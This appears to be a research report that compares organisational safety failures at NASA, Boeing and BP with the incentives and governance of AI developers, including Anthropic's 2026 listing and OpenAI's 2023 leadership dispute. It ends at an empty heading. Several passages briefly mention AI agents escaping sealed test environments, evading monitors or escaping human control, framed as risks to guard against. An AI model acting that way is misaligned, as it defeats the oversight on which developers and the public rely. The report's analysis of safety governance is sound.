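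Columbia fits this account only partly. Its managers held the engineers to procedure but broke their own rule requiring daily meetings during a flight. The board also included an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules among the organisational causes. The board's comparison of Columbia with Challenger does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* records.

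### Boeing's two crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two such sensors, which went against a long-standing engineering principle and a regulatory requirement, according to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

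Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX, obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that had grown too close to the company. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the test.

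Boeing had a conflict of interest similar to NASA's. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees do some of its certification work, so the company that sells the aircraft pays the people who check it for the government. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of respondents said they saw signs of undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The MAX team also had a countdown clock, much like NASA's screensaver.

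Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its characterisations call for some caution, but that is little reason to doubt the documents it cites. It supports a harsher reading of Boeing than Vaughan's of Challenger, because it describes a company withholding a worrying test result from a regulator rather than slowly getting used to a fault. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

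Congress responded with a law in 2020 that tightened certification and ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers started in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written safety procedures matched the international framework, but they were complex and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their role in them. Staff also doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

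A more encouraging finding was that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit that works for the FAA had made it harder for managers to interfere with the unit's members. But managers could still affect their pay and their ranking for furloughs (temporary lay-offs).

### The door plug

The panel had nearly finished its work when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which reported in 2025, traced the failure to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so nobody inspected the plug after the workers put it back, and the plane left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

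The investigators blamed Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, rather than the mechanics themselves. They also found that the FAA had not made the company fix repeated problems with its removal records. Their remedies included better training, closer oversight and a redesign to ensure that a reinstalled plug is fully closed. The redesign may be the most useful of these because it still works when someone forgets to fill in the removal record.

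The door plug failure was different in kind from MCAS, where Boeing misjudged how a new system and its pilots would behave together. Boeing knew how to do the door plug work and had a rule for it, but couldn't get people to follow the rule every time. This was a failure of management quality, the kind that better managers could most easily fix.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). After the blowout it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing certify some of its own new aircraft again. These decisions show that the FAA has become more confident in Boeing, but fewer defects would be stronger evidence that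 Boeing has improved.

### Texas City and the wrong number

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Many of the dead were contractors in temporary offices near the unit.

BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007. BP had worked hard on personal safety (preventing falls, burns and vehicle accidents), and its injury rates had improved. Its managers wrongly took this as a sign that process safety, the prevention of rare, large failures of the whole plant, was also in good order. The panel concluded that relying on injury rates had made it significantly harder for BP to see the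 danger.

Injuries and explosions mostly have different causes. Gloves, handrails and driving lessons prevent injuries but do nothing about a broken level gauge or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore. Explosions are also so rare that a growing danger leaves almost no trace in the accident figures. Take a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries | 40 | 20 |
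| Injuries per 100 workers | 2 | 1 |
| True chance of a major explosion that year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that the year passes without one | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Managers can see the first two rows, which suggest that the site has become twice as safe. The third row, which they can't see, shows that it has become five times as dangerous. If their bonuses also depend on the injury rate, they have little reason to look for other risks.

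The shuttle programme had a similar split. The Columbia board thought the programme's "shop floor" safety practices were effective, but its system for managing dangers to the whole vehicle was not. BP later repeated the mistake, along with its contractors. Executives visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work, on the same day that the rig exploded and killed 11 people.

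An AI company counts everyday incidents too, such as offensive answers, successful attempts to get round a model's refusals, and accounts it has banned for misuse. These incidents are worth counting because they harm people. But a company could halve its rate of harmful answers with a better chat filter without learning whether its monitors would catch an agent trying to leave a sealed-off test environment.

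The Baker panel wanted BP to measure the condition of its safeguards before any accident, as well as the failures they didn't prevent. An AI developer might do this by counting the hours when monitoring was down, the safety fixes past their deadline, and the exceptions to launch rules that nobody has reviewed for six months. NASA's neglected waivers would have looked alarming on such a list years before the Columbia accident. The panel also asked for an independent monitor to report on progress to BP's board for at least five years.

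### Do the patterns predict accidents?

Four patterns come up again and again in discussions of these cases, but they do not fit all three organisations equally well.

| Pattern | NASA (Columbia) | Boeing | BP (Texas City) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cuts | Deep and long-lasting | Less prominent than pressure on the schedule | Large cost-cutting targets after a merger |
| Reorganisation | Work moved to contractors and to less experienced analysts | A merger in 1997, but a later reorganisation protected safety staff | Mergers and a high turnover of refinery managers |
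| Safety staff without standing | The programme paid them | Managers could affect their pay | No senior leader for process safety in refining |
| Bad news stopping on the way up | Engineers' emails never reached the mission's managers | A worrying simulator test did not reach the regulator | Headquarters combined the refineries' figures, which hid each site's problems |

Budget cuts are the least consistent finding across the investigations. The Baker panel could not establish that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety, though it thought the company had not always provided enough. AI developers have been growing fast, so cuts like NASA's are not the obvious danger for them. These companies are more likely to resemble Boeing's MAX programme, with plenty of money and a deadline that nobody wants to move.

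Reorganisation can help or harm safety work. Shortly before Columbia flew, NASA and its contractors moved debris-damage modelling from California to Houston, despite an internal assessment that such moves would raise the risk because few experienced engineers wanted to relocate. Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit, however, helped. The effect seems to depend on whether the people who understand the danger keep their jobs and whether they gain or lose independence, rather than on how often the organisation is restructured.

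A pattern found in three disasters also proves little unless we know how common it is in organisations that had no disaster. Inquiries show how common it is among organisations that had one, but almost never among the rest. Suppose eight in ten firms with a major accident had weakened their safety staff beforehand. If eight in ten of the other firms had done the same, weakening safety staff would not predict accidents. If only two in ten had, the odds of a major accident would be 16 times as high at firms that weakened their safety staff as at firms that didn't.

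NASA flew 87 safe shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia, under many of the conditions that the board that investigated Columbia later condemned. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 2% per flight, NASA had about a 17% chance of 87 safe flights in a row, so those flights were weak evidence that it had solved its problems. Likewise, the Columbia accident does not prove that NASA's managers had become worse in the months before it.

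Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements of managers. After an accident, investigators can trace one warning back through the organisation, and every manager who passed over it looks foolish, but before the accident it was one of thousands of warnings. Before Columbia's last flight, foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about one in ten of the flights for which pictures existed, and those shuttles had all come home. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board replied that this comparison was only possible in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows there is a bullet.

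The Baker panel's evidence partly avoids these problems because the panel also studied four refineries that had not exploded. It found people tolerating serious departures from safe practice at all four, which suggests that such habits are far more common than disasters. The panel also found a much more open and trusting atmosphere at BP's Cherry Point refinery than at Texas City, but five refineries are too few to show how much this difference affected safety.

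The Boeing review is also useful because its members did much of their work without knowing that a door plug would come off. The review was already under way when that happened, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). However, the members did know about the two crashes, and other quality problems became public while they worked.

Earlier reviews of NASA had a mixed record of identifying safety problems. In 1999 the assessment team warned that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, and the Columbia board reached a similar conclusion four years later. But in 1996 NASA's standing safety panel had reviewed the plan to give contractors more work and found no unacceptable risk. An AI company that commissions a review should therefore not expect it to predict an accident, and probably shouldn't take much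 comfort from favourable findings.

The inquiries give strong evidence of how a safety official comes to stay silent, or how a doubt raised in a briefing gets left out of the summary, and it would be surprising if AI companies were immune to either. They give much weaker evidence of how far a particular reform lowers the risk. The case for giving safety staff their own budget, for example, rests on a plausible account of how it would help, a few good comparisons and a fairly modest cost.

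### Culture is not a part to install

Kroll and colleagues, who want AI companies to learn from disasters like these, argue that culture grows out of incentives, status and past decisions. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn managers against treating it, as they say engineers do, like an operating system that someone can install. Culture may let a junior employee object, but whether the objection stops anything depends on whether the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss.

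The psychologist James Reason, whose work the Boeing panel used, took a more practical view. He wrote in 1997 that organisations can engineer a safety culture by identifying and assembling its essential components. Boeing adopted his five components, which include cultures of reporting problems and learning from them, but the panel found its implementation inadequate and confusing. This seems to support Silbey, although Boeing constantly changed its procedures, and Reason also said that a safety culture emerges gradually from the persistent use of down-to-earth measures. Silbey and Reason disagree less about what managers should do than about how soon managers can say they have built a safety culture.

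An official critic can be useful, but appointing one isn't enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

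The most useful positive example comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the company holds back new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to do it openly and account for it afterwards. The budget works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

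An AI developer could do the same with, say, the number of hours its agents run unmonitored, though this would probably be harder to sustain. Customers notice when a website fails, so companies have a commercial reason to keep it reliable, but nobody outside the company notices a gap in monitoring that does no harm. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment to it has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

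Their article has the same weakness as the inquiries it draws on, because it leaves out companies that had the same habits and no disaster. They also reject the framing of AI itself as a source of catastrophe and want attention on systems already in use. They would therefore not endorse applying their lessons to a future model that escapes human control. But a company worried about such a model would need working alarms, and people free to raise them, at least as much as a refinery does.

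## How do chief executives, owners and financial pressure affect safety spending?

Companies tend to injure more of their workers when they are deep in debt, straining to meet a profit forecast or rushing to fill orders. Extra cash tends to make companies safer, provided it doesn't come with extra pressure to produce. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary workplace injuries, and much of it is correlational, though several studies used natural experiments. No comparable study of AI companies appears to exist, so applying the findings to Anthropic and OpenAI requires inference.

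### Which leaders run safer companies

The broadest summary of the research is Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (January 2026). The research institute RAND Europe screened 1,061 studies and included 80 on how senior managers affect safety at work. Companies whose leaders cared about employees' wellbeing and had a strong ethical commitment consistently had fewer incidents. Companies whose leaders were overconfident or focused on short-term results had more injuries. Companies also tended to do better when their chief executives stayed longer, though the evidence is preliminary.

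Only one of the 80 studies was a randomised trial, and 37 were either small studies of a single site or descriptive ones. The reviewers sorted the studies by type but did not appraise the quality of each one, so a careless large study could count as much as a careful one. The link between caring leaders and safety could also arise because accidents change how staff see their leaders. Staff at a factory that has just had three deaths are unlikely to describe the chief executive as caring, even if they did the year before.

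The evidence on tying executives' pay to safety is mixed, because it can make leaders more attentive to safety but sometimes leads people to under-report incidents. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low number of incidents would give its staff a reason not to record them. It could instead pay bonuses for finishing required tests before launch, but people can fake completed checks too, as a couple of the Bangladeshi factories did.

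One large study in the review, with almost 32,000 participants, found more safety incidents at companies whose chief executive was also the owner. Injury rates were lower at companies with powerful chief executives who had risen through formal appointments. This is a mild warning about founder-controlled companies, but owner-run firms differ from others in many ways besides who is in charge.

### A cent above the forecast

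Stock market analysts forecast large listed companies' quarterly earnings per share, and investors can react badly to even a tiny miss. A manager who expects a miss can cut training or make staff work faster to bring earnings up to the forecast or just above it. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, therefore looked for unusual injury rates at companies that had met the forecast or narrowly beaten it.

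Two researchers used US government injury records from 2002 to 2011 for workplaces belonging to 868 companies. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees where the parent company had met its earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents, and 3.69 at other workplaces. In their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers put the difference at roughly 12%. Among companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast, injuries were higher where output per worker had risen or discretionary spending, which includes training, had fallen.

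The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts. In each case, someone holds the company to account for its injuries fairly soon. If a government customer checked an AI developer's testing record before renewing a contract, that might therefore raise the developer's safety spending more than a mission statement would.

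*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially if their internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts may discourage neglect of safety in general, even if managers are tempted to neglect it in a quarter when they are about to miss a forecast.

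### Debt, cash and busy periods

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that companies whose debt was one standard deviation higher as a share of assets had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Debt had no link with injuries in the same year, which makes it less likely that the injuries had caused the debt.

Bad managers might still both run up debts and neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Broadly, companies that gained cash became safer and those that lost it became more dangerous. The researchers estimate that one standard deviation more cash flow cuts injuries by 8% to 12%. Bad management alone is unlikely to have produced the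 same pattern in three unrelated events. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite two studies in which airlines with thinner profit margins had more serious accidents, which are closer to the kind of harm people fear from AI.

When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain some control over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries then go up. This is probably because the lenders push for lower costs.

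Safety can also worsen when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, which sell at prices set by the world market. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its injuries per worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. A higher price makes an hour of safety training more expensive, because the metal that miners could have dug in that hour is worth more.

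Charles and colleagues separated the effect of having money from the effect of being busy by studying mines whose parent companies also mined other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the parent company had more cash but no new reason to speed up work at the mine being studied, and the injury rate there fell.

AI developers in 2026 look more like the mine whose own product has risen in price. They have money, but customers will pay for almost every chip they can get, so using a chip for safety experiments costs more in lost sales than it did a year earlier. This may partly explain why a rich company can leave its safety team short of compute.

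### Two ways of changing owners

Private-equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% after such purchases, although the evidence on debt would suggest a rise. The study covered purchases of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007, and compared workplaces in the four years before and after with similar workplaces elsewhere. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

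Injuries fell less after purchases that involved more borrowing, so debt still seems to have done some harm, but other changes outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. The owners also stood to gain from improving safety, because buyers pay more for safer companies. Companies whose injuries fell further were more likely to go public, which is usually the most profitable way for private-equity owners to sell their stake.

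Injuries may also have fallen because leaving the stock market relieved the pressure for quick results. They fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and it does not fit well with the finding that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries to begin with.

The best evidence on how joining the stock market affects a business comes from coal mining. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) studied US mines that a listed company had bought or whose owner had sold shares to the public. Violations that were unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average mine. The researchers found no increase in the most obvious dangers. The mines also produced 13% more coal per hour of work.

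All of this happened in years when coal prices were falling. In those years shareholders found it hard to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers had to look efficient to keep their jobs. The change appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, which suggests that private owners had taken more care when they lived among the miners.

Only 68 of the 1,411 mine owners were ever listed on a stock exchange, and they were not listed at random. But Gilje and Wittry compared each mine with itself under different owners, which rules out many other explanations. Their result is more relevant to AI than most injury studies because the managers took extra risks that rarely go wrong and that outsiders can't see. Disclosure rules can help guard against this. The paper cites a 2017 study in which mines became safer, and less productive, after US law made listed owners include safety records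 in their financial reports.

### Options and recalls

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed today. The executive makes a lot of money if the share price doubles but loses nothing if it halves, because they don't have to use the option. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, explains that boards grant options partly to offset the caution of chief executives who have a job and a reputation to lose.

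Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options went on to have more product recalls. According to a press account quoted in the blog post *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay raised the probability of a recall by 35%. If ten companies in a hundred would otherwise have had a recall, that means three or four more. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer.

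Product recalls are a better comparison for AI than workplace injuries, because faulty products harm customers. But the companies studied came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Also, a board that wants bold products may grant more stock options and accept more recalls, without the options causing the recalls.

### Why safety loses the argument

A safety measure is sure to cost money right away, but its benefit is uncertain and may come after the manager who paid for it has left. Cohn and Wardlaw add that because serious accidents are so rare, the benefit is hard to measure, which makes the spending hard to justify to investors. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company.

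Suppose a developer could delay a model for a month to do more tests. It would lose $300 million in sales, and the tests would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, and the developer would pay for a tenth of it.

| Hypothetical one-month delay | The company's own accounts | Everyone's costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $300 million | $300 million |
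| Damage if the accident happens | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Average saving from halving the risk | $50 million | $500 million |
| Result | Loses $250 million | Gains $200 million |

The delay is worth it for the world but not for the company, even if its managers calculate honestly and care about the long term. In practice, the managers would know only the $300 million figure. They would have to guess the two probabilities, and a launch team could argue for lower guesses.

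Insurance normally helps with this problem because it makes a company pay a premium this year for a distant risk. In Caskey and Ozel's study, injuries rose less where they cost more to insure, probably for this reason. But Anthropic has told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

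### Anthropic's money and its bills

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trading opened on 19 November at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion.

The amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November contains the best public figures on any frontier developer's finances. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It reported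 a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge.

A company with that much cash can afford as many safety researchers as it can find. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can easily pay the roughly $70 billion due within 12 months, but to pay the rest it has to keep growing fast or raise much more money.

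Anthropic's cloud computing commitments resemble debt. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that most of these agreements are noncancelable, so Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it uses the chips. If a safety problem delays a model, Anthropic still has to pay on schedule while it waits for the revenue. This pressure would probably first reduce the time allowed for testing and the chips available for research, since a safety team's salaries are tiny compared with the cost of either.

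Staff also have a financial interest in the share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which reproduces an NPR report. That averages about $44 million each, though founders and early employees must hold far more than recent recruits. Legal experts told NPR that worries about the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Shares are at least better than options in this respect, because shareholders lose money if a disaster ruins the company.

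OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that by the end of September Sam Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the sale while safety risks were mounting. In the same week OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. A listed company could presumably have done the same, but it would have had to explain the lost revenue to many more shareholders.

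### What a legal structure can protect

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have to weigh the public good as well as profit. This gives them more room than directors of an ordinary company to spend money on safety that will never pay for itself, or to refuse a takeover offer. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a very generous offer may be breaking their duty to shareholders, even if they distrust the buyer. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example.

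The company still has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit and whether it has provided one. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its October prospectus but also tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve that purpose.

Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Their single special share, which pays no dividends and can't be sold, lets them elect four of the seven directors, but only three freely. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees nominate the seventh director, who might have the casting vote, but they need the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

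The seven founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they effectively choose the other three directors. Public shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders to replace the leadership. This would make Anthropic very different from the listed coal companies, whose managers may have cut corners because they feared for their jobs.

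The arrangement gives much less protection if the founders themselves want to spend less. A company spokesperson said in 2023 that the trustees could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They can only choose directors and hope that the directors will act. The founders can also dissolve the Trust if all seven agree and they have the support of a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces and neutralise them.

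The balance shifts if the founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row in the group that holds their share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses. Zvi expects the Trust to run the company from then on, but thinks its members look better suited to overseeing a company in general than to judging AI safety.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Later fundraising has probably reduced the percentage. The stake could make the Foundation very rich and let it fund outside safety research, but it also gives the Foundation a reason to want the company to grow, which Anthropic's trustees don't have.

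| Arrangement | What it can protect | What it can't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors who choose safety over some profit | Any particular amount of safety spending |
| Founders' majority vote at Anthropic | The budget, from shareholders who want quicker profits | The budget, from the founders |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A group of directors who don't owe their seats to investors | A team's chips or testing days this month |
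| OpenAI Foundation's stake and appointment rights | Grants to outsiders, and the option of replacing directors | The company's own safety budget, unless the directors enforce it |

None of these arrangements sets a minimum for staff, compute or testing time. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was far more specific than anything in the table, but by most accounts the team still did not get the resources it was promised.

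### The argument for getting rich first

Many people in the industry think commercial success makes safety work possible. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models and would not give in to business pressure. He argued that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He had earlier told Fortune that businesses want models they can understand and control, so safety helps sales (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)).

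The evidence supports part of this. Companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study became safer when they received cash, and a developer without revenue could not build the frontier models that its safety researchers need to study. The evidence from mines also suggests that the source of the money matters. Money from selling shares comes without new orders to fill, like the money a mine received when its parent's other metals rose in price. So the roughly $79 billion that Anthropic itself received from the sale should do more for safety than the same amount from extra sales. But most of the company's growth comes from customers who want more of its products now.

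The claim that customers pay for safety is weaker. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps the bank's data private. But it has little reason to pay for research on whether a much more capable successor might escape human control, because its rivals and everyone else would suffer as much as it would if that happened.

Anthropic's filing is also less firm than its chief executive's statements. In the filing, the company acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Zvi reads the document as playing down how much the company would give up for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down development only if the rest of the industry did too. Prospectuses are a poor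 guide to what leaders will do because lawyers write them to prevent lawsuits, but a speech on the day of a share sale is not much more reliable.

A listing at least makes the question easier to study. Analysts will now publish quarterly forecasts for Anthropic, so researchers could use Caskey and Ozel's method to check whether models get less testing when the company only just meets those forecasts. They would need Anthropic to disclose how many days it spent testing each model, and with only four quarters a year, collecting enough data would take a long time.

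## What does the evidence on OpenAI's leadership show?

Former colleagues of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have testified under oath that he told people conflicting things and that the board stopped trusting what he told it. Some of their complaints concerned safety reviews of new models. Their testimony is good evidence of poor management at the top of OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. It is much weaker evidence that any model became more dangerous as a result, and it does not show whether the cause was confusion or a wish to launch quickly.

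Most of the testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, produced the fullest public record of management inside an AI developer. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, which helped them attack his honesty.

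### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. In its announcement, the board said that he "was not consistently candid" with it (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three who did not work for the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, before the trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The independent directors asked for screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept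 it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She quickly began working to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

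That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run the combined company. Sutskever opposed this and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. They help explain why employees feared for the company, but they don't show that the directors fired Altman to help a rival.

### The witnesses and their interests

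Nearly everyone who testified about Altman's management had something to gain or a decision to defend.

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer until 2024 | Runs a rival company that has hired many OpenAI staff |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Wrote the memo and runs another AI company, but still owns part of OpenAI |
| Helen Toner | Director until November 2023 | Voted to fire Altman, who had discussed with Sutskever asking her to leave the board |
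| Tasha McCauley | Director until November 2023 | Voted to fire Altman |
| Shivon Zilis | Director from 2020 until Musk launched his own AI company | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety employee until late 2024 | Left when OpenAI dissolved her team; Musk's lawyers called her |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Defendant; Musk wanted the court to remove him |
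| Zico Kolter | Director since August 2024 | Helps oversee the safety work he was defending |

Sutskever's criticism is more credible because he had financial reasons to protect OpenAI. His stake in the company has grown in value since he left, and he thinks the company probably pays his legal fees. Murati's interests are mixed, since she competes with OpenAI but also helped to bring Altman back.

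### What Murati said about safety

The jury watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She accused him of creating chaos, undermining her and setting executives against each other. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that after his return he kept delaying important decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) attributes the chaos to Musk instead. That is probably a mistake, because Musk left the board the year Murati joined the company.

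Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the dismissal and blamed their handling of it for "complete and utter chaos". Toner criticised Murati in a deposition, saying she had been waiting to see how things would turn out without realising that she would decide the outcome.

"My issues with Sam were very much around management," Murati said, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. This doesn't show that she had no concerns about safety, and one of her examples involved a safety review. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She was describing a management problem that affected safety work, but she did not claim that Altman cared too little about safety.

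### One witness behind two accounts

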